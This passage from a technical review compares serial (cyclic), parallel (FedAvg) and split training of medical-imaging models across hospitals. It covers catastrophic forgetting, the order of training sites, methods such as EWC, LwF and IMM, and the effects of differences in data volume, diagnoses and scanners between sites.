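Unequal hospital sizes also had a benefit. When Manthe and colleagues shuffled the scans and divided them among 23 sites, FedAvg scored 0.878 after 300 rounds, compared with 0.891 for the real, uneven hospitals. This is probably because large hospitals take many steps per round and move the shared model quickly, while 23 small sites all move it slowly. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* reports a similar benefit from mixing large and small sites when training a network to detect Alzheimer's disease on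 MRI scans.

### Finding lesions in head scans

Later comparisons of serial and parallel training on real scans have not all favoured parallel training. *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images* covers aneurysms and brain metastases. The aneurysm task used three hospital datasets of 105 scans each. The datasets came from different makers' scanners, and one used weaker magnets than the other two. Radiologists also labelled the datasets differently, painting the aneurysms pixel by pixel in two and marking them with spheres in the third. For brain metastases, scans from a public database were divided by scanner maker to form three sites.

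The score in the table is the average share of lesions found at seven false-alarm rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan.

| Training scheme | Aneurysms | Metastases |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.462 | 0.602 |
| Parallel, 1 epoch per round | 0.434 | 0.654 |
| Parallel, 2 epochs per round | 0.352 | 0.592 |
| Parallel, 4 epochs per round | 0.410 | 0.605 |
| Cyclic, 1 epoch per visit | 0.340 | 0.603 |
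| Cyclic, 2 epochs per visit | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| Cyclic, 4 epochs per visit | 0.379 | 0.574 |

Cyclic training scored highest for aneurysms and parallel training for metastases, but neither result is strong evidence. The test sets held 45 aneurysm scans and the scans of 16 metastasis patients, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so most of the differences between scores are within the noise. Cyclic training's aneurysm scores of 0.340, 0.506 and 0.379 for one, two and four epochs follow no trend, which suggests that the 0.506 was partly luck.

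The statistical test also checked only whether distributed training was better than pooled training. Its p-value is the share of random resamples of the test scans in which the distributed model failed to beat the pooled one, so a small value would favour distributed training. None was below 0.05. For cyclic training with one epoch per visit, the aneurysm p-value was 0.993, meaning the pooled model did at least as well in over 99% of resamples. A test in the other direction would have found the cyclic model significantly worse. The finding that distributed training did at least as well as pooled training therefore holds only for the best of the three settings in each case.

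### Serial training that held up

*Multi-institutional Travelling Model for Tumor Segmentation in MRI Datasets* (Souza, Tuladhar and colleagues, 2022) reports that cyclic training did not cause catastrophic forgetting on brain tumour scans from real hospitals. The model trained on each hospital's data up to five times, in ascending, descending or random order. More cycles helped whatever the order, and the model reached a Dice score of 0.676, compared with 0.667 for pooled training. Both scores are far below the 0.903 that Manthe and colleagues got from pooled training on a later version of the data, so the result may reflect a weak baseline more than an absence of forgetting.

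In a harder test, Souza, Stanley and colleagues trained a network to tell Parkinson's patients from healthy people using 1,817 MRI scans from 83 centres, some of which had only one to four scans for training. Label skew was extreme, since 44 centres had only healthy people and six had only Parkinson's patients. The researchers compared training at the centres in a fixed order with reshuffling the order every cycle, for up to 30 cycles.

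The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Cyclic training reached 83%, compared with about 80% for pooled training. The reshuffled order did better than the fixed one in every configuration. With one or two epochs per visit, it matched pooled training after about 24 cycles, but with five epochs per visit it never did.

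Reshuffling the centres resembles pooled training, where the images arrive in a new order each epoch. With a fixed order, the same centres always train last, and the finished model may be biased towards them. The authors suggest this as one possible cause among several, and say they had no measure of forgetting to check it.

The study did not include parallel training, so it cannot show that serial training is better for small centres. The test scans also came from the same 83 centres as the training scans. Where every scan from a centre is healthy, a network could learn to recognise the centre's scanner and classify its scans as healthy without detecting signs of disease. Pooled and cyclic training would both benefit from this shortcut, so the comparison between them may still be valid even if the networks would not score as well at a new centre.

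Theory gives some support to reshuffling. The proof by Li and Lyu described earlier assumes a new random order every round, and they tightened the result in *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2024). They derived upper limits on the error of serial training for several types of loss. These limits are lower than the known limits for parallel training, at least when sites differ a lot. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, they also showed that the limits cannot be improved much. For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, they proved only the upper limits.

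When sites differ little, the choice between serial and parallel training may hardly matter. *Foundation model-driven distributed learning for enhanced retinal age prediction* compares the two on simulated sites, using retinal photographs to estimate age. With 2,400 participants, the average error was 3.42 years for serial training, 3.41 for parallel and 3.37 for pooled, and the differences were not statistically significant.

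<!-- Note to editor: this section leaves out Sheller et al. (2020), *Federated learning in medicine*. The researcher's note says a tool marked that article "not to be used" and asks you to confirm its use, and I found no confirmation. These parts of the brief rest on it and are missing: single-site models on other hospitals' scans, the held-out-site scores, the 2.26-fold epochs, site order and last-site bias, and the "best local" v "random local" comparison. They can go in once you confirm. -->

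## Image noise at one hospital and a change in training order

The hospitals in the brain-scan studies differed in many ways at once, so those studies cannot show how much forgetting one particular difference causes, or whether an unusual hospital does more harm at the end of the sequence than in the middle. Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They set up five sites with similar images, added noise to the images at one, and then moved that site from fifth to third in the training order. They also compared several methods that limit forgetting without exchanging images.

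### Five sites, one of them noisy

Huang and colleagues used everyday photographs, not medical images, from ten categories of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel pictures. They shuffled the pictures and gave each site 800 for training, 200 for validation and 100 for testing. At one site they added Gaussian noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The standard deviation was 25, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so about a third of the pixels moved by more than a tenth of the full range.

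All five sites had the same number of images and the same mix of categories, so noise was the only systematic difference between them. This is a fairly mild case of acquisition skew. Pooled training scored 57.30% without the noise and 55.62% with it.

In single-pass training, the small nine-layer network trained for up to 50 epochs at each site. In cyclic training, it trained for 10 epochs per visit and visited each site five times. The score for each run was the final model's accuracy on each site's test photographs, averaged over the five sites. There were only 500 test photographs, so one percentage point is five photographs. Huang and colleagues repeated each run 30 times with different random seeds, which measures the variation due to chance in training but not the variation due to the choice of photographs.

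Their baseline, which they call fine-tuning, was the plain serial training of the earlier studies. They first settled two details of it, one of which was to pass on the state of the optimiser, the procedure that uses slopes to update the weights. Their optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, so passing these on along with the weights triples the traffic. Doing so seemed to help in a first comparison of single-pass training without noise (51.80% against 49.20%), but 30 repeats of the better setting averaged 49.49%, so the gain may have been chance.

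The other detail, whether sites shared an output layer, mattered a great deal. The output layer is the last layer of the network and turns what the network has detected into an answer. Research on forgetting often gives each dataset its own. With a separate output layer for each site, accuracy fell to about 20%, where guessing would give 10%. This happened because later sites changed the shared layers, and the earlier sites' output layers no longer matched them. Using one output layer for all sites avoided this.

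### Methods for limiting forgetting

Most of the methods that Huang and colleagues compared add a term to the loss at each site:

loss = L_task + λ · φ(θ_prev, θ)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the site's own images, θ is the weights during training, and θ_prev is the weights received from the previous site. φ measures how far the model has moved from the received one, and λ sets how much that distance counts in the loss. With λ = 0, the method is plain fine-tuning.

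Three of the methods penalise changes to important weights:

loss = L_task + λ Σₖ Ωₖ (θₖ − θₖ,prev)²

Here Ωₖ is the importance of weight k to the earlier sites. The penalty is large for changing an important weight and close to zero for changing an unimportant one. The methods differ in how they estimate importance.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, estimates it after training at a site has finished. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the formula as

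Fₖ = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θₖ)²]

For each image x with label y, the site calculates how sharply the log of the model's probability for y changes as weight k changes, squares the result, and averages the squares over images. This takes little computation. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images gave a stable estimate on a standard collection of everyday photographs.

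The two-site example with a single weight shows why EWC ought to work. The model first trains at site A until w = 0, then moves to site B. A's loss has a curvature of 1, so the importance of w is set to 1. With λ = ½, the penalty at B is w²/2, which is exactly A's loss. Training at B therefore minimises the sum of both sites' losses and ends at w = 8, the same answer as pooled training. Training at B first and then at A also gives 8. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old site's loss, because it is accurate only near the old weights and treats each weight separately although weights act together.

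Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates importance during training. It adds up how much each weight's movement lowered the loss and divides by the square of the distance the weight moved:

sₖ = −∫ gₖ(t) · θₖ′(t) dt

Ωₖ = Σ sₖ / ((Δθₖ)² + ε)

Here gₖ is the slope of the loss, θₖ′ is the speed at which the weight moves, and Δθₖ is the weight's total change at a site. The sum runs over the sites visited so far, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Memory aware synapses (MAS) instead measures, after training, how much the network's outputs change when a weight changes.

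Learning without forgetting (LwF) puts no direct limit on the weights. It limits changes in the network's answers:

loss = L_task + λ · L_KD(M(x, θ_prev), M(x, θ))

M(x, θ) is the set of probabilities that the network gives for image x, and L_KD, the knowledge distillation loss, grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. Suppose the model a site receives gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat, 25% a dog and 5% something else, and the label is "cat". The ordinary loss pushes the cat probability towards 100%, while the distillation loss pushes all three probabilities back towards their original values. The site calculates both losses on its own images, so it needs nothing from earlier hospitals except the model. Huang and colleagues also tested encoder-based lifelong learning (EBLL), which adds a second penalty to LwF for changes in the network's internal description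 of an image.

Incremental moment matching (IMM) trains at each site with a weak penalty that treats all weights alike, and afterwards merges the models that the sites produced:

θₖ(merged) = Σᵥ αₖ,ᵥ θₖ,ᵥ

Mean-IMM, the simple version, gives every site v the same share α. This resembles FedAvg with equal site weights, except that the sites trained one after another. In mode-IMM, a site's share for each weight is proportional to that weight's importance at that site. If both sites in the two-site example trained to convergence with a negligible penalty, mean-IMM would give w = 5 and mode-IMM would give (1 × 0 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 8.

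Unlike the generative replay of Qu and colleagues, none of these methods sends images or codes for images.

### Fifth place and third place

The table gives percentage accuracy after cyclic training. The "each site alone" row is the average for models that trained at one site only.

| Method | No noise | Noisy site fifth | Noisy site third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 57.30 | 55.62 | 55.55 |
| Each site alone | 39.26 | 39.12 | 38.86 |
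| Fine-tuning | 56.18 | 50.20 | 52.51 |
| EWC | 56.03 | 50.73 | 52.17 |
| SI | 55.47 | 49.54 | 51.15 |
| MAS | 50.82 | 40.05 | 42.23 |
| LwF | 56.33 | 54.67 | 53.61 |
| EBLL | 56.62 | 54.90 | 53.59 |
| Mean-IMM | 55.34 | 54.17 | 52.72 |
| Mode-IMM | 55.23 | 54.42 | 52.67 |

When all sites were alike, fine-tuning came within about a point of pooled training, and no other method did significantly better. Noise at the last site lowered performance by less than two points with pooled training and by six with fine-tuning. Most of fine-tuning's drop was due to forgetting, since LwF, EBLL and both forms of IMM recovered most of it.

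Huang and colleagues conclude that sites with unusual data should go last, but their figures support this only when training also uses a method to limit forgetting. With plain fine-tuning, putting these sites last was worse by 2.3 points. That gap is about five standard errors (30 runs, standard deviation under two points), so it is very unlikely to be chance. With LwF, putting them last was better by 1.1 points, which is about two standard errors and could be partly luck. EBLL and the IMM methods gained between 1.3 and 1.8 points, which is clearer evidence of a benefit.

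In cyclic training, the swap also changes less than it seems to. The four clean sites held random samples of the same photographs, so both orders repeat the same kind of cycle, with four clean sites and one noisy one, but start and stop at different points. When the noisy site is third, the model trains at two clean sites after its last noisy visit, which presumably repairs some of the damage. Groups that use plain fine-tuning might get the same benefit by training for two more visits or by keeping the version of the model from before the last noisy visit.

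LwF does worse when the noisy site is in the middle of the loop because the method preserves the incoming model's behavior, good or bad. A model coming from the noisy site has adapted to noise, and the next site trains its own copy to match that model's outputs. Huang and colleagues make the same point about single-pass training, where an inferior model in the middle of the sequence affects all later training.

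With noise at the fourth and fifth sites, LwF scored 52.63%, fine-tuning 50.51% and pooled training 54.82%. LwF was still significantly better than fine-tuning, but it now trailed pooled training by more than two points, up from one.

Single-pass training showed the same pattern with lower scores. When the noisy site came last, fine-tuning scored 46.51% and LwF 48.21%. When it came third, fine-tuning scored 47.75% and LwF 46.99%.

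The choice of first site also matters. Huang and colleagues picked a weak and a strong model from those trained at the first site and started all 30 single-pass runs from one or the other, with the noisy site last. Fine-tuning reached 47.1% from either start. Mean-IMM scored 44.82% from the weak model and 50.67% from the strong one, because the first model's weights stay in the average permanently. LwF scored 47.52% from the weak model and 49.91% from the strong one. So for a single pass with Mean-IMM or LwF, it makes sense to begin at a hospital that can train a good model by itself.

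For cyclic training they instead advise moving the model on from the first site before it converges. They suggest that a converged model sits in a minimum of the loss that later training can hardly escape. With the noisy site last, the advice held for LwF, which scored 54.67% after 10 epochs at the first site and about 52.5% after 50. It did not hold for fine-tuning, which scored 50.20% after the short start and 52.11% and 50.75% after two long ones.

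### Why the importance penalties did not help

EWC and SI did no better than fine-tuning, with or without noise, and MAS did far worse. Part of the reason may be the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1 for EWC, SI, MAS and LwF, but the importance measures have different scales, so the same λ can be too weak in one method and far too strong in another. They also tried other values and report the results for SI in single-pass training. As λ rose from 0.1 to 1, 10 and 100, accuracy became steadier but fell from 48.0%, which is hardly different from fine-tuning, to 46.97%, 46.08% and 44.72%.

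A more basic reason is that researchers designed these penalties for a network that learns several different tasks, where the weights that matter for the first task should stay fixed while the others change to fit the second. The penalties did prevent the collapse when each site had its own output layer, the usual arrangement for separate tasks. Hospitals that train one shared model all have the same task, so the weights that matter at one hospital are probably the ones that need to improve at the next. Huang and colleagues also tried the reverse, changing the important weights and holding the unimportant ones fixed, but this did not beat fine-tuning either.

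### Leaving the noisy site out

Huang and colleagues tested whether leaving out a hospital with noisy images helps, using single-pass training from the strong starting model. Fine-tuning scored about the same with all five sites (47.11%) as with only the four clean ones (46.89%). Excluding the noisy site lowered LwF's score from 49.91% to 47.58% and mean-IMM's from 50.67% to 49.25%, and both drops were statistically significant.

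The test images came from all five sites, so a fifth of them were noisy. The noisy site's training data probably helped partly by giving the model practice on such images, and the averages do not show whether the model would have done better at the four clean sites without that data. Still, excluding the noisy site brought no benefit for a shared model that has to work at all five hospitals.

### Retinal photographs and brain tumours

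Huang and colleagues then ran the methods on medical images with naturally occurring differences. For diabetic retinopathy, they sorted 2,379 photographs from two public collections into five sites by original image size, which stands in for the camera. The sites ranged from 155 to 852 photographs, and the share of diseased eyes from 18% to 61%, so this split has quantity and label skew as well as acquisition skew. They used balanced batches at each site to reduce the effect of the label skew.

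For brain tumours they used a U-Net to outline the tumour core (the dead tissue and the part that takes up contrast dye) at four sites. The first three sites had gradient-echo MRI scans, and the last had spin-echo scans, in which grey and white matter look more alike. In the table, the retinal results are percentage accuracy and the tumour results are Dice scores from 0 to 100.

| Method | Retina, single-pass | Retina, cyclic | Tumour, single-pass | Tumour, cyclic |
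|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 79.69 | 79.69 | 73.81 | 73.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.21 | 72.45 | 65.56 | 67.08 |
| EWC | 54.57 | 73.26 | 64.23 | 66.56 |
| LwF | 61.09 | 74.35 | 66.44 | 73.45 |
| Mean-IMM | 61.22 | 74.53 | 67.07 | 68.06 |
| Mode-IMM | 63.76 | 74.96 | 66.38 | 67.85 |

On the retinal photographs, cycling through the sites several times helped far more than any of the special methods. Cyclic fine-tuning beat single-pass fine-tuning by 15 points. LwF and IMM added about two more points, a statistically significant gain, but still fell about five points short of pooled training. The single-pass results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 7 to 10 points) that none of the differences between single-pass methods is significant. The smallest site had only about 31 test photographs, yet the average weighted all sites equally.

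On the tumour scans, LwF with cyclic training closed nearly the whole gap to pooled training, but neither LwF nor cyclic training helped much alone. IMM's performance dropped severely early in cyclic training. Huang and colleagues explain that a segmentation network has to label every pixel, so its output is more sensitive to the exact weights, and averaging the weights of several half-trained models can produce a bad model.

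The spin-echo site came last in training. After training on it, fine-tuning lost a lot of accuracy at the first site, while LwF did not. This fits the advice to put unusual sites last and use a safeguard, but it does not test that advice, because neither medical test was repeated with the sites in another order.

*Continual learning framework for a multicenter study with an application to electrocardiogram* tests a change in training order on heart tracings from real hospitals. It reports fine-tuning a model on four collections, from smallest to largest and in reverse. Going from small to large, the model scored 0.994 on the Shaoxing collection and 0.584 on PTB-XL. Going from large to small, it scored 0.839 on Shaoxing and 0.856 on PTB-XL. A model trained on all four collections merged together scored 0.977 and 0.842, respectively. With plain fine-tuning, the order therefore strongly affected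 how well the model did on each collection.

The group that ran the noise test later used LwF to limit forgetting in a brain metastasis model. In *Multicenter Privacy-Preserving Model Training for Deep Learning Brain Metastases Autosegmentation*, the model was trained in Erlangen and then in Zurich, where some patients had metastases near the surface of the brain. After plain fine-tuning in Zurich, the model marked false metastases near the edge of the brain in Erlangen's patients too. It still found 91.5% of Erlangen's metastases, but only 36.2% of its detections were real. With LwF, it found 87.4%, and 85.5% of its detections were real.

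The result was similar when the Erlangen model was sent to Stanford, where patients had 12.2 metastases per scan, compared with 2.2 at Erlangen. Across both hospitals, the F1 score was 0.593 with fine-tuning, 0.786 with LwF and 0.807 with pooled training. Sending the model back and forth four times with LwF lowered the F1 score to 0.749.

For the metastases that the models found, however, the fine-tuned model drew better outlines than LwF. On a measure of how much of the outline lies within a millimetre of the reference, the fine-tuned model scored 0.821 for Erlangen and Zurich together, and LwF scored 0.737. A clinic that checks every detection by hand anyway might prefer the fine-tuned model's greater sensitivity and better outlines, despite its false alarms.

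### Importance that fades from round to round

A penalty for important weights assumes that the network will not see the old data again. In cyclic training it will. Song, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Cyclical Weight Consolidation*, adapted the penalty to this. Each site minimises

loss = L_task + σ Σᵢ Cᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,prev)²

where C is a running record of how important each weight has been to the sites so far. After training, a site estimates the importance E of each weight for its own data and adds it to the record. At the start of each new round, the first site gets a reduced version:

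C(first site, next round) = γ · (C(last site) + E(last site))

Song and colleagues used SI to estimate importance. The attenuation rate γ is below 1, so old estimates fade as the model returns to the sites and those estimates become outdated.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and over 10,000 photographs of skin disease in seven categories, each time with four simulated sites. They divided the images among the sites at random, and a smaller value of the parameter α gave the sites more uneven mixes of categories. The table gives the balanced accuracy for the skin photographs, which is the average of the accuracies for the seven categories, so that common conditions do not dominate.

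| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 39.28 | 43.05 | 46.37 |
| Cyclic | 34.70 | 48.47 | 49.58 |
| Cyclic with consolidation | 45.67 | 56.39 | 54.75 |

The gains over plain cyclic training are between 5 and 11 points. On the everyday photographs with α = 0.1, plain cyclic training scored 28.38%, the new method 44.22% and FedAvg 46.07%. With the penalty, sites could also train longer between transfers. On the most unevenly divided digits, plain cyclic training took 37 rounds to reach 75% accuracy with one epoch per visit and 39 with eight. With consolidation, it took six rounds with one epoch and three with eight.

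The scoring favoured the serial methods, though. Each figure is the best test-set score at any point in training, and Song and colleagues scored the serial methods four times a round, after each site's turn, but FedAvg only once. Frequent scoring is more likely to record a temporary peak when a method's accuracy swings up and down, and real hospitals could not use the test set to find that peak. Plain cyclic training swings the most, so the figures probably understate consolidation's advantage over it and overstate consolidation's advantage over FedAvg.

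The strength σ also had to be chosen carefully. In a test on everyday photographs, σ = 1 left noticeable oscillation, while σ = 10 reduced it and gave better accuracy. At σ = 100 the oscillation vanished, but accuracy levelled off at a lower value because the network could hardly learn anything new.

An independent test in *SFedKD* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable to consolidation. It divided each of several collections among 100 simulated sites, and ten sites took part in each round, in a new random order. On everyday photographs with very uneven categories, consolidation scored 55.16% and serial training without it 54.66%. On skin photographs from HAM10000, the collection behind the earlier skin test, consolidation scored 59.06% and serial training without it 62.88%, though these scores varied by several points between runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that the sites' importance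 estimates conflict, so that a penalty protecting one site's weights blocks learning at another. The set-up may also matter, since each site took part in only about one round in ten, whereas consolidation was meant for a fixed loop of four sites.

Their own method extends the idea behind LwF by using several models from the previous round as teachers at each site, instead of only the model that has just arrived. A teacher gets more weight on the wrong answers (how likely the cat photograph is to show a dog) if its site had a very different mix of categories, and more weight on the right answer if the mix was similar. The method scored 65.28% on the skin photographs and 61.56% on the everyday ones. The server has to know each site's mix of diagnoses to choose the teachers, and each site has to receive several models instead of one.

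### Order effects when a server holds part of the network

In split learning, each site holds only the first layers of the network and a server holds the rest. A training step works like this:

1. The site runs a batch of images through its layers and sends the outputs, called activations, to the server.
2. The server runs them through the remaining layers, works out the errors and updates its own weights.
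3. The server sends the slopes for the cut point back, and the site uses them to update its layers.

Sites with weak computers can then train large networks. In some versions the site also keeps the last layers, so the diagnoses stay there too. But the server usually works through the sites one after another, so its part of the network is trained serially even though no model travels between hospitals.

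Madaan, Gawali and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning*, measured the effect of training order on chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled as suspected tuberculosis or not. The 8,708 training images came from five sites: three private hospitals (A, B and C) and two public collections (D and E). The researchers trained the network with each site first and again with it last, and scored it both times on that site's own 500 test images. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures the network's agreement with the radiologists beyond chance.

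| Site | Training images | Split learning, site first | Split learning, site last | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,816 | 0.111 | 0.303 | 0.233 |
| B | 3,772 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.539 |
| C | 1,150 | 0.453 | 0.706 | 0.643 |
| D | 880 | 0.479 | 0.579 | 0.610 |
| E | 1,090 | 0.679 | 0.751 | 0.679 |

Every site did better when it trained last than when it trained first. Site B supplied 43% of the images, yet its results were near-useless when it trained first and good when it trained last. Training last also gave a better model than FedAvg at four of the five sites, and training first gave a worse one at four. Hospitals in such a group would therefore have reason to compete for last place, and any fixed order would need their agreement. Parallel training needs no agreement on order, and FedAvg's results did not depend on which site was listed first.

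Madaan and colleagues also added sites one at a time and tracked kappa on site A. With two sites, A's kappa was 20% lower when A came first in training rather than last, and with all five sites it was 63% lower. Training order was not the only cause of A's low kappa, which also fell under FedAvg, from 0.351 with two sites to 0.233 with five. The other sites' images were evidently a poor match for A's, regardless of order.

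Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning*, studied a hybrid in which the server averages the sites' layers after every round but still trains its own layers on one site after another. They used everyday photographs in ten categories, with a single category making up 80% of each site's images. The model was consistently most accurate on the categories that dominated at the last sites in the sequence. Its overall accuracy after 100 rounds was 43%, compared with 80% when the sites' data were alike.

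They compared a fixed order with a random order in each round. For a small network on these photographs, the fixed order reached 45% accuracy and the random order 35%, with a wider gap between the best category and the others under the random order. In other settings the two were closer, and random order was occasionally a little more accurate. Souza, Stanley and colleagues had found the opposite for Parkinson's disease, where reshuffling the centres helped in every configuration. Their centres trained the whole network in turn, while here only the server's part trains serially, but the studies differ in too many other ways to say which difference explains the opposite results.

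Accuracy also rose when the cut was moved to keep more layers at the sites, which meant that more of the network was averaged and less was trained serially. With strongly uneven data, averaging the whole network, as in FedAvg, gave 54% accuracy. When the sites were alike, split training did better than FedAvg. Keeping more layers at the sites also helps privacy, since Huang and colleagues note that attackers can rebuild images from shared activations more easily when those come from an early layer. However, it requires more computing at the sites, which is the burden that split learning is supposed to remove.

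Tirana and colleagues propose a remedy called Hydra. The server keeps several copies of the network's last few layers, assigns each copy to a group of sites with similar mixes of categories, and averages the copies at the end of each round. A site late in the sequence no longer overwrites what the last layers learned from a different group. With ten copies and a random order, accuracy rose from 35% to 66.5%, compared with 55% for parallel training. Accuracy was 47% with only two copies. The extra copies require no additional computing at the sites, but each site must tell the server how common each category is in its data. A hospital would therefore disclose how many of its patients have each diagnosis.

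## Parallel training with controlled differences between hospitals

In parallel training, no hospital's data comes last, but differences between hospitals can still harm the shared model, and some kinds do far more damage than others. Qu, Balachandar and Rubin (2021) compared these kinds in *An Experimental Study of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Methods* by dividing two medical datasets among four simulated hospitals and introducing one kind of skew at a time.

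One collection was the retinal photographs used in the earlier studies, with 6,000 patients for training. The other was 2,603 PET brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-term study of people with and without the disease. A ResNet-34 learned to sort the PET scans into four levels of tracer uptake, using 1,896 of them for training.

Qu and colleagues tested FedAvg with one local epoch per round, cyclic training with the same number of steps at every site, and FedSGD. In FedSGD, each site computes the gradients for a single step and sends them to the server, which updates the shared model immediately. No site takes several steps alone, so FedSGD is the closest of the three to pooled training.

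### Unequal numbers of images

Qu and colleagues measured quantity skew by the standard deviation of the site sizes. For the PET scans, it ranged from 0, when each of the four sites had 474 scans, to 649, when they had 66, 111, 282 and 1,437. All sites had the same mix of labels.

With equal sites, all three methods came close to pooled training. At the strongest skew on the PET scans, accuracy fell by 7.0% with FedSGD and 8.9% with cyclic training, while FedAvg held up well. The two methods that lost accuracy both favoured small sites. FedSGD weighted all four sites equally in every step, so a scan at the smallest site had about 22 times the influence of one at the largest. In cyclic training, every site took the same number of steps regardless of its size.

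FedSGD and cyclic training both did well on the unequal splits after FedSGD's gradients were weighted by the number of images at each site and cyclic training used the proportional steps of the 2020 study. FedAvg needed no correction because each site trained for one epoch and the server weighted each site's model by the size of its dataset.

### When unequal sites did better

In October 2026, *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* reported that splitting training data unevenly between sites can give better results than splitting it evenly. The task was to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using ADNI's MRI scans, with the same share of patients at every site. With 800 training scans in total, eight sites with 100 scans each reached an average area under the ROC curve of about 86% over ten runs, while seven sites with 50 scans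 each and one with 450 reached about 90%.

The study's hypothesis is that the large site trains a better model, which the small sites then receive and build on. Manthe and colleagues' similar brain tumour result is probably due to large sites moving the shared model faster, and the same explanation applies here. When copies are weighted by site size, as in FedAvg, the average copy has trained on 100 scans per round in the even split and 275 in the uneven one. More fundamentally, training approaches pooled training as more of the data is held at one site.

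The advantage shrank as the researchers added scans, but the design does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of a more even split. They raised the total from 800 to 3,200 scans in steps of 800, adding 100 scans to every site each time, so the large site's share fell from 56% to 23%.

The MRI study's results are compatible with those of Qu and colleagues, whose performance losses came from methods that ignored site size. Both studies found that FedAvg copes with unequal sites, and Qu and colleagues' 1,896 PET scans are in the range where the MRI study found smaller differences. Two broader comparisons agree. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, found that quantity skew had little influence on FedAvg. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that quantity skew had no effect on the final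 model for any of the aggregation methods it covers, and attributes this to the similarity of the sites' data.

Newer methods can be less accurate than FedAvg. In *Beyond Fixed Rounds* (2026), FedAvg averaged 82.4% accuracy under quantity skew, compared with 41.0% for FedGamma and 32.9% for FedWMSAM, two recent alternatives.

### Unequal diagnoses

Label skew lowered accuracy much more. Qu and colleagues kept the sites the same size and measured the skew with the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, as in the generative replay study. The mean can reach 1 with four labels, and it was 0.90 for the most skewed PET split. Accuracy fell by 26% with FedSGD, 23% with FedAvg and 32% with cyclic training.

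Their correction extended the 2020 study's weighted loss function to four labels and to the parallel methods. With cyclic training, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 32% to 17% on the PET scans and from 12% to 3.9% on the retinal photographs. It helped the parallel methods little under strong skew, and on the PET scans it increased FedAvg's drop from 23% to 28%.

To find out why, Qu and colleagues tested each site's version of the FedAvg model on every site's test scans. At two of the four sites, the local version did worse on its own test scans than versions from other sites. This was odd because all the sites should have held the same model after averaging.

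The sites' versions of the model differed only in batch normalisation, a standard component of networks such as ResNet-34. During training, it subtracts the current batch's mean from the signals inside the network and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It also keeps running estimates of the mean and variance for use in testing. The usual implementation of FedAvg averages the weights but leaves these estimates at each site, so each hospital tested the same weights with its own estimates. When the server averaged the estimates too, FedAvg with the weighted loss improved by 16% on the hardest PET split, recovering roughly half of the performance lost to the skew.

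Batch normalisation probably also explains why FedSGD did so badly. Without it, one FedSGD step across equally sized sites would be the same as one pooled step on all four batches. But each site normalises its own batch, and a batch with almost only one label has a different mean from a mixed one. Communicating more often cannot fix this. Some methods deliberately keep batch normalisation local, but they are designed for sites whose images differ more than their diagnoses.

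### Different scanners

To study acquisition skew, Qu and colleagues made three uneven versions of the PET split. In the first, they reduced the resolution of the scans at three of the four hospitals by factors of 4, 3 and 2. In the second, they gave each hospital's scans a different mix of noise and motion blur. In the third, they used real scanner differences by grouping scans from seven manufacturers into four sites by manufacturer, keeping site sizes and labels as even as they could.

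They compared each method with pooled training on the same images. Blurred scans are harder for any model, so only the loss beyond that of pooled training is due to keeping the sites apart. They concluded that acquisition skew, like label skew, is "a critical hurdle" for real use. They did not test any corrections, but suggested sharpening, noise removal or matching the images' brightness distributions as future work.

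### Why the average drifts

FedAvg has a problem separate from batch normalisation whenever sites take more than one step between averages. Let w be the shared weights at the start of a round and η the learning rate. Let gₖ be the slope of site k's loss at w, and Hₖ its curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. Let pₖ be site k's share of all the images.

1. After one step, site k is at w − ηgₖ.
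2. Its slope there is approximately gₖ − ηHₖgₖ.
3. After a second step, it is at w − 2ηgₖ + η²Hₖgₖ.

The server averages these positions. Pooled training follows the same steps with the average slope ḡ and the average curvature H̄, and ends at w − 2ηḡ + η²H̄ḡ. The terms in η match, and the gap between FedAvg and pooled training is

η² Σₖ pₖ (Hₖ − H̄)(gₖ − ḡ)

With K local steps, the gap is about K(K − 1)/2 times the gap with two steps if the learning rate is small. It is zero with a single step. It is also zero if the sites' slopes differ but their curvatures are the same, because the differences in slope then cancel in the average. FedAvg goes wrong when the sites whose slopes push the model in one direction also have higher or lower curvature than the rest.

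The next round pulls the model back towards the best shared value by an amount proportional to ηK. The two effects balance at a distance from that value proportional to η(K − 1), which agrees with the result from *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning*. In the two-site example with a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a distance of 0.096, and the repeated steps gave 0.10.

Real networks have uneven losses whose curvature changes during training, so the formula is only a guide, but large drift does occur in practice. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that accuracy fell by up to about 55% when each device held a single category. It traced the fall to the distance between the averaged weights and those from pooled training. This distance grew with the difference between each device's mix of categories and the overall mix.

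Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that the problem is inherent to FedAvg. For some bowl-shaped losses, FedAvg's error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to one over the square of the number of rounds, whatever the learning rate, even if every site takes part in every round and uses all its images at each step.

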